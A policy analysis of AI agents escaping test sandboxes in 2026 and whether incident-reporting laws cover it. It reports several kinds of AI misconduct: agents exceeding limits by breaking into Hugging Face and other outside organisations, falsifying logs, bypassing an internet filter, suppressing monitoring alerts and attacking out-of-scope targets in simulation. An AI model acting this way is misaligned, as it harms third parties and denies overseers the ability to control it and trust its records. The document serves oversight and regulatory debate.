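In July 2026 OpenAI tested how well its models could hack. According to the company's first public account, which Common Dreams quotes, the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had turned off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks, because it couldn't measure their hacking ability if they refused to hack.

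The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox whose only link to the internet was an internal service that fetched software. They got out through that service and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI believes they were looking for the answers to the test. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points out that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

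The attack lasted about two and a half days, from 11 to 13 July. METR, a non-profit research group that OpenAI allowed to investigate, reported that around 1,200 agents had found a hidden message board and that 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on 16 July. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) dates OpenAI's discovery to 20 July, and OpenAI told the public the next day. OpenAI therefore learned about the attack because Hugging Face had noticed it.

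OpenAI may have had earlier warnings. Mission Local reports that the company acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. METR could not determine whether there were earlier warnings because OpenAI limited METR's investigation to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. METR also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

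A company that doesn't check its agents' logs may not start the clock under SB 53 or the EU's Code until a victim calls.

### Five other events

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state also says that agents reached foreign government databases containing sensitive health information, presumably in the same incident. It says OpenAI and outsiders identified such attacks only after the one on Hugging Face, so the Medicare access probably went unrecognised for weeks.

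On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that the evaluations dated back to April. They involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 systems.

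In Google's case, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies while a contractor was testing it. The case supports KQED's warning in July that silence from Google and other developers did not mean they had avoided such failures.

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to limit its internet access and sent a query to an outside chatbot. Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI made the incident public within a week. The chatbot's operator was the only outsider involved and seems to have suffered no harm.

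The last event happened entirely in simulation, so nobody was affected. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks switched off. The institute's test involved supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims through software or suppliers they rely on. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) reports that the model completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for it and the targets were outside the scope of its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. The institute knew about the attacks first because it was running the test, and it published the finding on 28 September.

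### How the laws classify the events

None of the six events is known to have injured anyone or caused close to $1 billion in damage. That rules out three of SB 53's four kinds of critical safety incident and leaves only the fourth, deception of the developer.

In the table, an answer is "settled" if the law's wording and the known facts leave little room for dispute, "arguable" if a company and a regulator could each make a reasonable case, and "unknown" if it depends on facts that OpenAI has withheld from the state. "Absent deception" means SB 53 could apply only if the model had deceived its developer. The last column applies the definition that New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later replaced. Under that definition, an unrequested action or a failure of controls was reportable if it gave evidence of an increased risk of severe harm.

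| Event | SB 53 | EU rules | Evidence of risk (never in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Arguable, though the state says no | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably yes |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | Settled: no, absent deception | Arguable | Arguable, probably yes |
| Anthropic: three organisations | Settled: no, absent deception | Arguable | Arguable |
| Google: three companies | Settled: no, absent deception | Arguable | Arguable |
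| OpenAI: training run of 20 September | Arguable, probably no | Arguable, probably no | Arguable |
| GPT-6 Astra in simulation | Settled: no | Settled: no | Arguable, probably yes |
| OpenAI's other losses of control in testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

California says OpenAI lost control of its agents in testing more than 80 times, and the last row covers the rest of those incidents.

The New York and Illinois laws would have given the same answers as SB 53, because they copy its definition.

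### What California said about the threshold

Jonathan Snow, deputy director of the homeland security division at the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a hearing of the State Assembly's privacy committee on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

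Neither statement identifies which part of the definition the attack failed to meet. The spokesperson's reason doesn't fit an attack by OpenAI's own models. It would be a good reason if thieves had stolen customer records from OpenAI, because that would be a cybersecurity incident that would reveal little about its models.

The office was plainly right about the three kinds of incident that require harm. The deception clause is more difficult, and an important fact about it emerged only when METR published its report on 26 August, 16 days after Snow spoke at the hearing.

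### Faked logs and the deception clause

The deception clause covers the attack only if the agents used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. In July, Arnold and Llerena wrote that this was possible but uncertain. The agents might simply have used every available means of solving the task, and it was unclear from the public accounts whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

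METR's finding that agents faked parts of their logs fills much of that gap, though how much depends on what the logs were for. If OpenAI's monitors relied on them to see which commands an agent had run, the agents deceived the developer by faking them. But if only the program that scored the test used them, OpenAI could argue that the agents cheated on the test without affecting its monitoring.

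OpenAI might also argue, less flatteringly, that its agents could not have subverted monitoring it did not have in place. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. A developer that monitors its agents less closely may therefore have fewer incidents to report under this clause.

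SB 53 also excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's description, which says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI's test measured hacking, and nothing suggests that its designers wanted to see whether agents would falsify their logs. Arnold and Llerena also think the deception arguably falls outside the exclusion.

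An earlier test at Anthropic is closer to what the exclusion covers. In April, according to KQED, a researcher challenged an early version of Mythos to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then found its own way to the wider internet. Any deception in the first step would have been part of what the researcher was testing for. The exclusion less clearly covers the second step, because the researcher hadn't asked for it.

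The last condition is that the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubt that the attack met it, since it did limited financial damage, hurt nobody, and fell far short of the mass harm the law describes. Their objection is fair, but the clause concerns what an event reveals about future risk, and an attack that does little damage can still reveal a lot about that risk.

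OpenAI's own statements support the view that this one did. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the company called the attack a "warning shot" and described it as evidence that, without proper safeguards, capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions no human directed. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes both unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control.

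OpenAI could reply that the break-in may have demonstrated increased risk, but the law requires the *deception* to demonstrate it. If the agents had attacked Hugging Face in the same way but left accurate logs, the attack would have been just as alarming, and the clause wouldn't apply. This argument follows the law's wording closely, but an agent that attacks a company and falsifies the record is more dangerous than one that only attacks, because its developer will take longer to stop it.

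The state's answer was therefore reasonable on 10 August but is harder to defend now. If the faked logs made the attack reportable, and OpenAI learned about them no later than METR's publication, the 15-day reporting period ended by 10 September.

OpenAI also seems to think SB 53 leaves a gap. In August it asked California to amend the law to require monitoring of models "under training or evaluation". Chen reports that the company wanted developers to look for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The break-ins at Hugging Face and at Anthropic's three organisations would probably fit that description, whether or not the models had deceived anyone. However, the passage Chen quotes does not mention reporting what the monitoring finds.

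### Other possible cases of deception

The 20 September training run raises the deception question in a simpler setting. The run wasn't an evaluation designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion probably doesn't apply. If the agent got past the filter by making a forbidden request look like a permitted one, it used deception to get around OpenAI's own control. But it used the connection to consult a chatbot, which is weak evidence that a catastrophe has become more likely. The state could cite OpenAI's decision to pause so much other work as evidence that the company took the risk seriously. OpenAI could answer that it was being careful, and that treating caution as an admission would discourage companies from being cautious.

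A stronger candidate may be a discovery that OpenAI reported in early October. According to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, the state says OpenAI found that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. These agents were in internal use, so the exclusion for evaluations would not normally apply. An agent that suppresses an alert to hide what it is doing is close to the clause's central case. Much depends on whether the agents actually did this, because the clause covers a model that "uses" deceptive techniques, not merely one that could.

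### Close calls under the EU rules

The attack on Hugging Face is more likely to be reportable in the EU than in California. OpenAI signed the Code of Practice, and on the wider reading of the Code's five-day rule, a cyberattack on a real company is reportable regardless of how much harm it does. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, its first report was due on 25 July. The announcement it published on 21 July would not have met this requirement, because the report has to go to the AI Office.

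On the stricter reading, whether the incident had to be reported depends on the damage. When KQED published its article, it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to Hugging Face's customers or partners. They may have caused an infringement of data protection law if they took Europeans' personal data, but there may have been no serious harm to report if they took only test answers.

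OpenAI might also rely on the exclusion for testing before a model goes on the market. CBS News describes one of the two models as unreleased, which implies that the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, had already been released. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale in the EU, the exclusion does not cover its part in the attack.

The Medicare access is harder to classify because the victims were outside Europe. If the portal had been French, taking patients' records would probably have infringed EU data protection law, and so counted as a serious incident. But that law mainly covers organisations established in the EU and people who are there, so taking Australians' records may not have infringed it. The state of California has a similar interest in what the agent did, wherever the server was. Neither EU nor California law makes clear whether the access had to be reported.

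Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI to another attack, this one on a victim inside the EU, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident before the press reported it. Under the Code, it would raise the same question as the attack on Hugging Face, since the agents took over a real organisation's site. If the owner lost important data or a lot of business, the incident might also qualify as serious harm to property on the stricter reading.

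The misconfiguration is no defence for Anthropic under the Act, so whether the company had to report depends largely on which of the three models were on the EU market at the time.

A contractor ran the Gemini test. Google has the reporting duty as the model's provider, but the contractor may be the first to know what happened. Suppose the contractor finds a break-in on 1 June and tells Google on 1 July. Google could argue that its five days to report under the Code began on 1 July. A regulator might answer that a company can't avoid knowing about its own tests by paying someone else to run them. Developers could prevent this dispute with contracts that require immediate notice.

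The last two events are easier to judge. An agent that asks a chatbot a question does no serious harm, and it would be hard to call the failure of OpenAI's own filter a serious cybersecurity breach. The UK institute's simulation had no real victim.

### Close calls under the wider definition

New York's 2025 definition fits the attack on Hugging Face well. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, and OpenAI's controls had failed. The incident must also be evidence of an increased risk of severe harm, which is hard to deny because OpenAI itself described the attack as a warning. Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believes SB 1047, his vetoed California bill with similar wording, would have covered the attack. He is probably right, although he is defending his own bill.

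The misconfigured evaluations at Anthropic are less straightforward. If testers tell a model to break into a target and accidentally connect it to a real company, the model may have done exactly what they asked, so its behaviour wouldn't be unrequested. It could still be a critical failure of controls, because the test should have been configured so that the model couldn't reach real companies.

But a failure of this sort mainly reveals careless testing. Anthropic could argue that the risk of severe harm from its models was the same as before. A regulator could respond that the next badly configured test might expose a hospital. Both arguments are reasonable, and the 2025 definition doesn't specify whether the increased risk must come from the model or can come from how its developer handles it.

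The simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra harmed nobody, but they are some of the clearest evidence of increased risk. The attack on Hugging Face proves that OpenAI's agents could break into a real company, but a regulator can't learn from it how often such agents would try, or whether a newer model is more likely to. The UK institute ran the same kind of test on two models, and the newer one attacked more than four times as often. Because this definition had no exception for tests, OpenAI might have had to report the result to New York.

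The institute switched off OpenAI's filters for the test, so OpenAI could object that the test overstated the danger of the product customers would get. That objection matters much less for internal testing, where OpenAI switches off the filters itself.

### Whether any company filed a report

It isn't publicly known whether any company filed a report with California about these events. The state said that the Hugging Face attack fell below the threshold, but OpenAI may have sent a report anyway. According to KQED, OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them. That could mean a call to the federal police or a filing under SB 53.

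A company could also have mentioned an escape in its periodic summaries of risk from internal use, which are as confidential as the incident reports. Even the incident reports that reach the legislature may omit information that a company calls a trade secret (CalMatters, 2025).

The state's first annual report will be anonymised and may not show whether OpenAI reported an incident. Even if it lists no incidents, OpenAI may have filed a report that the state decided did not qualify.

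### The investigations and the lawsuit

Authorities have learned more from investigations than they are known to have learned from reports. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Bonta, announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack, and later that month he served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena. He could do this whether or not the attack met SB 53's definition of an incident. But investigators have to know there is something to investigate, and in this case they knew because Hugging Face had caught the intruders and disclosed the attack.

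Fifteen other state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that such testing was safe. The group includes Texas and Florida, but none of the three states with a frontier AI reporting law. Its members relied on general laws, such as consumer protection and data privacy laws, which they say OpenAI may have broken.

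On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* describes it as the first suit by a state specifically over the alleged cyberattacks. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to Khaleej Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), and makes two claims.

The first is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control and constant oversight, while knowing its safeguards were inadequate and failing to follow its own policies. The claim therefore depends largely on whether OpenAI's assurances were true.

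The second claim is public nuisance, which in California means conduct that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people, such as a factory polluting a town's river. The state argues that unsafe testing puts anyone with an internet connection at risk, and that this potential harm outweighs the testing's social value. OpenAI will probably argue that most of those people have not been harmed. Unlike a factory's neighbours, who usually notice the pollution, most internet users have never encountered one of OpenAI's agents.

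The provisions cited at the head of the complaint cover unfair competition and nuisance, and do not include SB 53. The state can therefore sue OpenAI over an attack that another state office has said OpenAI did not have to report.

The state wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, a fifth of the maximum penalty for a single failure to report under SB 53. The total could be much larger if the court counted every customer misled by a false statement. For a company of OpenAI's size, an order to change how it tests models would probably matter more than either amount.

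Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and its test environment was flawed. This helps to show that OpenAI was at fault. But under a rule that requires reports of increased risk, a company could use the same reasoning to avoid reporting, by saying the attack only confirmed what it already knew. OpenAI's description of the attack as unprecedented, by contrast, suggests that nobody could have expected it, but also that it revealed something a regulator would want to know.

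OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The other labs' incidents support his first point but are weaker evidence against the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

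No court had ruled on either claim when International Business Times UK reported the filing. Bonta repeated his accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The Standard's *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*. The case seems to have had no further filings by then.

### The 80 losses of control

In its complaint, the state alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. KPBS notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

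The admission came during the attorney general's investigation, though the complaint's introduction does not say whether it answered a specific question in the subpoena. The state says OpenAI otherwise provided little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages with outsiders. It also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knows of. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Mint reports that in September the company had published a framework for disclosing such incidents, which promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain".

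Bonta has called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". As International Business Times UK rightly cautions, these are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been no more serious than the query to a chatbot on 20 September. The figure also comes without the total number of agent runs, so it doesn't show how often such incidents happen. Eighty losses of control would suggest that OpenAI can barely contain its models if they occurred in a thousand runs, but not if they occurred in a hundred million.

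The term "loss of control" is disputed. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected in July that using it confuses autonomy with a badly designed goal in a task people gave the AI. Common Dreams quotes her as saying that few people understand the limits of sandboxes or the tools testers give models. On her account, many of the 80 cases might be better described as failures of test design, though a company whose server an agent had entered would still want to know about them.

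SB 53 counts loss of control only if it injures or kills someone, so the choice of words matters less than it might seem. Even if OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times without causing injury or death, and had admitted this to the attorney general, that clause would not have required it to report any of the incidents.

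## Whether and how to require reports of near misses in internal AI testing

No law in force clearly requires a developer to tell a regulator when its AI agent escapes from a test, copies a file from a stranger's computer and leaves. A duty to report near misses would change that, but there are good objections to it. Lawmakers would also have to word it carefully, because a developer could file no reports or a thousand depending on which events trigger the duty.

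### The case for a duty

The case rests on four premises:

1. Internal tests give the earliest evidence that a model is dangerous.
2. People outside the company can't see that evidence.
3. Companies won't reliably volunteer it.
4. An authority that received it could do something useful with it.

If all four are true, a reporting duty would probably prevent some harm, though it could still cost more than it was worth.

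Developers test a model for months before customers get it, and in hacking tests they may switch off the filters that customers will face. They therefore see dangerous behaviour earlier than anyone else and in a stronger form, but they don't see all of it. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on what AI regulators can learn from the industrial revolution, notes that OpenAI's testing missed numerous capabilities of GPT-4 that emerged after its release. Reports from internal testing would therefore have to supplement reports from users.

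Outsiders rarely see what happens in internal AI testing. Charnock and colleagues point out that policymakers can't assess risks from developers' internal use of their models if only the company knows about them. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical safety incidents too, according to the digest in the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, so a hospital could in theory report a break-in if it knew that the intruder was an AI agent. But if a monitor stops the agent just before it gets in, there is no victim to report the near miss.

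It is less clear whether companies keep this evidence to themselves. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, as Constantin points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026). It also told the EU's AI Office about the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. But Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, which made silence riskier, and OpenAI had signed the EU's code of practice, which probably required a report.

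An event that no outsider has noticed and no law clearly covers would test the premise better. During an investigation, California's attorney general learned of about 80 losses of control at OpenAI, not all of which the company had made public. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI said after a panel discussion of the escapes that voluntary reports "have proven insufficient". Forlini reported the watchdog's allegation that OpenAI withheld risk assessments it had promised to publish. If true, that would suggest the same.

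Companies can stay quiet about an escape without being dishonest, and they have a reason to. A developer that announces one attracts journalists and investigators, whom a competitor can avoid by saying nothing about the same kind of escape.

A regulator could use a report to warn other companies. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw in a server that passed on software packages, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. Other developers may run similar servers, and the regulator could tell them to check without naming OpenAI. The regulator could also send in experts. Charnock and colleagues describe how UK and US government testers found weaknesses in unreleased safeguards from Anthropic and OpenAI, which the companies then strengthened. David Rein, of the research group METR, spent three weeks attacking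 part of Anthropic's internal monitoring of its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

AI developers in the United States don't need a licence, so no authority there could suspend one in response to a report. AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* also objects that incident reports and audits don't address how developers build their sandboxes. It quotes the security researcher Dan Guido, who called the Hugging Face attack "a containment failure with the safeties turned off". A report doesn't repair a sandbox, but anyone writing a safety standard for sandboxes needs to know how they have failed, and so far a few companies hold most of that knowledge.

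### Trivial reports

Test agents often run into barriers, for example by following a link to a blocked website or trying a password that no longer works. If developers had to report each of these events separately, officials would receive more reports than they could handle. Opponents of SB 53 were already complaining about needless paperwork in 2025, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, and drug and nuclear regulators have had to narrow reporting triggers that were too broad.

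The objection is strong against a duty to report every attempted escape, but weak if developers must report only successful escapes, which should be much rarer. Developers could also report attempts as monthly totals. Their computers already log what agents do, so compiling a total should take little work once software has sorted the attempts.

However, a total can hide a serious attempt. One of a thousand blocked requests, for example, may have involved the agent forging a supervisor's approval. A law could require companies to report such attempts separately, but someone at the company would then have to decide which attempts qualify. This would bring back some of the judgement that made California's disengagement reports hard to compare.

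### Incentives to test or monitor less

The most serious objection to requiring reports of near misses is that a badly designed duty could make testing less safe. A company will have fewer escapes to report if it runs fewer dangerous tests, and may have none to report if it doesn't read its logs. A developer that spent heavily on monitoring would then look worse than one that spent nothing.

Requiring monitoring as well as reporting would help. The law could set a minimum share of runs that developers must monitor, make them keep the logs, and count the reporting deadline from when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the escape. Developers could also report how many runs they conduct, so that a company that tests a lot wouldn't look reckless merely because it reports many near misses. Companies also need to keep testing to learn whether their products work.

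Regulators would still find it hard to tell how well the monitoring worked. A company could monitor every run with software that misses most escapes, and its reports would look excellent. Inspectors could check by hiding a few staged escapes in the logs and seeing whether the company reported them. The prospect of such checks might help even if they were rare. Charnock and colleagues cite research by Vinten and colleagues which found that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

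### Leaks of security details and trade secrets

A useful report explains how the agent got out, which could help a criminal or another company's agent do the same. Charnock and colleagues warn that misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend, could use details of safeguards to evade them. A report could also reveal to competitors that a company was training a new model, months before the company wanted anyone to know.

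Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only general summaries and sending the sensitive details to regulators through secure channels. SB 53 already exempts incident reports from California's public records law, which weakens the objection that reporting could expose sensitive information. But other developers can't learn from reports that stay secret, so the authority would have to share the lessons without the details, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

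The authority's own computers are a bigger worry, because they would hold ways to escape from every major developer's tests, and some of those methods might still work. As a precaution, companies could leave the technical details out of the first report and let officials read them at the companies' offices.

### Punishment of candour

Mandatory reports can provide evidence for a lawsuit. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it faced an investigation, demands from 15 other state attorneys general and then a lawsuit from California. The suit is about what OpenAI allegedly did and what it told the public, not about its disclosing the attack, but the case may still make other companies' lawyers wary of disclosure.

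Lawmakers could bar the authority from using a report to punish the company that filed it, while still letting the authority punish companies that fail to report. The FAA accepts a similar limit on its use of pilots' reports to NASA. The protection should cover the report, not the event. If an AI agent wipes a shop's order records, the shop should still be able to sue, and the attorney general should still be able to use evidence from other sources. Otherwise a careless developer could escape the consequences of almost any event by reporting it promptly.

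Barring the use of reports against the companies that file them would not remove the incentive to stay quiet. A prosecutor who can't use a report may still hear of it and know where to look for other evidence, and no law can stop customers from going elsewhere. The protection would help most with near misses, where there is usually no victim with a claim.

### An office that can't use the reports

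*Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* argues that a frontier AI bill may do little for safety without strict enforcement and expertise inside the regulator. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, makes a related criticism of California's law in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). It says the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and will have to depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

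A weak office could even do harm, because the public may assume that someone is dealing with the reports, and a company whose agent later causes an accident can say it warned the state.

The usual reply is that the office will hire experts once it has reports for them to read, and has little reason to hire them before then. That is plausible if there are only a few reports. Perhaps a dozen companies in the world train models at this scale, so a few good engineers could probably investigate every successful escape, but they could not investigate every attempt. A law could also require the office to reply to each report within a fixed time and to publish each year what it did with the reports, which would at least make inaction visible.

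### What should trigger a report

An invented example shows how much the choice of reporting trigger matters. Alder, a developer in San Francisco, runs an agent a million times in a month. In 1,000 of those runs, the agent tries to get outside its test environment, and in ten it succeeds. In nine of those ten, it looks around Alder's own network and stops. In the tenth, it reaches the booking system of a dentist in Lyon and copies the appointment list, but nobody is injured.

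| Trigger | Reports from Alder | What the trigger would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Injury | 0 | Everything that happened, including the dentist's stolen list |
| Effect on a third party | 1 | The nine escapes that stayed inside Alder's network |
| Containment breach | 10 | The 990 failed attempts, and any harm an agent does without leaving its boundary |
| Attempted breach | 1,000 | Attempts that Alder's monitors don't notice, and any harm an agent does without trying to leave |

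An injury trigger is the easiest to apply, but it would have missed all the known escapes of 2026.

A trigger based on effects on third parties is easy to justify, because someone outside the company has been harmed. It needs a minimum level of effect, or an agent that loaded a newspaper's home page would count as having affected the newspaper. Its main weakness is that whether an escape must be reported depends on luck. If all ten agents got out through the same flaw, a regulator could learn nearly as much about that flaw from the nine that stayed in Alder's network as from the one that reached Lyon. Alder may also not find out about the effect on the dentist until the dentist complains, whereas it should be able to see from its own logs that an agent left the test.

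A containment breach is a technical fact, like anthrax escaping from a safety cabinet, so a developer can identify one without predicting what might have happened next. But the developer decides where the boundary is. If Alder gave its test agents unrestricted internet access, the agent that robbed the dentist would not have crossed any technical boundary. Lawmakers could set a minimum boundary themselves, for instance by treating any computer as out of bounds if the developer neither owns it nor has permission to use it in the test. Developers would also have to write down their own boundary before each test, so that they couldn't widen it afterwards.

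An attempted breach is the most informative trigger for a report, but the least practical. If an official spent an hour on each of Alder's 1,000 reports, reading one month's worth would take about six months. It's also hard to define an attempt. For example, an agent that requests a blocked page because a manual linked to it has not tried to escape in any meaningful sense.

Failed attempts are still worth counting. Suppose Alder's next model makes 5,000 escape attempts in a million runs instead of 1,000, but only ten succeed, as before. The new model tries to escape five times as often, and only Alder's sandbox prevents many more breaches. A regulator who received reports only of breaches would not see this increase.

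A law could therefore require a separate report for each breach or effect on a third party, and a monthly total for attempts. Alder would file ten reports and one monthly total. The total would probably be less reliable than the individual reports, because each company would decide what to count as an attempt.

### Why the number of runs matters

Birch, another invented developer, reports five breaches in the same month, from only 100,000 runs. Alder reported ten, so a newspaper that printed the two counts without the numbers of runs would make Alder look twice as bad.

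| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Agent runs | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Containment breaches | 10 | 5 |
| Breaches per million runs | 10 | 50 |

Birch's agents escape five times as often as the other company's. Birch had only five breaches, but the difference is probably not due to chance. If both companies had the same underlying rate and each escape were independent, Birch would have five or more of the 15 breaches less than 1% of the time.

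But the escapes may not be independent. If a tester at Birch left one connection open and five agents used it on the same afternoon, Birch had only one fault, and the comparison with Alder means much less. Reports should state which escapes had the same cause.

The number of runs can also be misleading. Birch may specialise in hacking tests while most of Alder's runs are harmless coding exercises. One company might count a week of work by an agent as a single run, while the other starts a new run every hour. Miles per disengagement was a poor way to rank self-driving cars for similar reasons. Regulators would need the number of runs for each kind of test and some measure of how long the runs lasted.

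They would also need to know how many runs the company monitored. If Alder checked only half of its million runs, it found ten breaches in 500,000, or 20 per million. Its record then looks only two and a half times as good as that of a company that checked every run.

Developers may object that these figures reveal how much research they are doing. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies could give sensitive computing figures in normalised or summarised form, and the same could work here. Alder could publish its rate of breaches and give the number of runs only to the regulator.

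### Elicited behaviour

Evaluators deliberately provoke misconduct, and lawmakers could handle the results in several ways. Exempting everything that happens in an evaluation would be a mistake, though it is the simplest option. It would exclude most of the known escapes of 2026 along with the planned results.

SB 53 exempts deception only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it. A near-miss law could do the same for other behaviour, so that Alder wouldn't have to report an agent that used a password left out as bait. Alder would have to report the agent if it used that password to get into the payroll system, which nobody had planned. The law could require a dated test plan so that developers couldn't claim later that they had planned it. But a vague plan to study "unsafe actions" would cover nearly anything, so an official would occasionally have to read the plans.

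Under this narrower exemption, developers still wouldn't have to report alarming results from tests that went as planned. Lawmakers could remove the exemption, but then a developer that ran 10,000 tests for deception might have to file thousands of reports about a model it already knew was deceptive.

Another option is to exempt individual events and require a report when a model's overall results are much worse than the previous model's. This is close to how drug companies report animal tests. But this rule would miss gradual change. Suppose a report is due only if the rate of deception at least doubles from one model to the next. A developer whose rates were 2%, 3%, 5% and 9% would never have to report, even though its latest model deceives people more than four times as often as the first. Comparing each model with a fixed starting point would solve this.

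### Simulated targets

A sensible law would not require a report each time an agent breaks into a mock company that its testers told it to attack. The harder case is an agent that also attacks a mock supplier outside its task, but harms nobody and stays within the test.

If the law covers only attacks on real targets, the regulator will miss useful evidence from simulations, which can show how often a model attacks things it shouldn't, as the UK AI Security Institute's did. But if the law covers every simulated attack, most reports will show only that hacking tests are taking place.

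As a compromise, developers could count attacks on out-of-scope simulated targets in the monthly total and report any large change between models, without reporting each attack separately. A developer could keep its total low by building mock networks with nothing out of scope to attack, so the regulator would also need to know how many tests gave the agent a chance to misbehave.

Testers may also believe they are running a simulation when they have connected an agent to a real company by mistake. The law should then treat the target as real, whatever the agent or the testers believed. Otherwise, the misconfiguration that caused an accident could also exempt it from reporting.

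### Tests by contractors

If Alder hires a small firm to run its hacking tests, the firm may know about an escape before Alder does, as in the Gemini case. If only Alder has to report, and only once it knows, it has a reason not to ask the firm, and the regulator would miss anything the firm kept to itself.

The law could instead treat Alder as knowing whatever the contractor knows. The deadline would then start when the contractor noticed the theft from the dentist, so Alder would want to hear about it at once. This seems the best of the options, though it fails if the contractor hides its own mistake for fear of losing the work.

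Requiring the contractor to report directly would help in that case only if the contractor feared the penalty for silence more than it feared Alder. It would help more when the contractor is willing to report and Alder isn't. The contractor might not know some of what the report needs, such as how much computing went into the model. The regulator would also sometimes receive two accounts of one event, which is a nuisance but can be useful when they disagree.

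Universities and charities test models too. The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes that the 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act exempted universities, while SB 53 did not. If a contractor's duty to report had a similar exemption, a university laboratory would not have to report a model's escape, even if it was testing a commercial model for the developer. Staff at any organization that runs tests would also need protection from retaliation, which SB 53 doesn't give to contractors.

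### Which government should receive the report

Alder has its offices in San Francisco and runs its tests on rented servers in Texas. It has now stolen from a dentist in Lyon. Each of these locations could be the basis for a reporting duty.

| Basis for the duty | Who hears about the dentist | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the developer is based | California | Attacks on Californians by foreign developers' agents |
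| Where the test runs | Texas | Any test that the developer moves to a place with no such law |
| Where the effect falls | France | Escapes and attempts that affect nobody outside the company |

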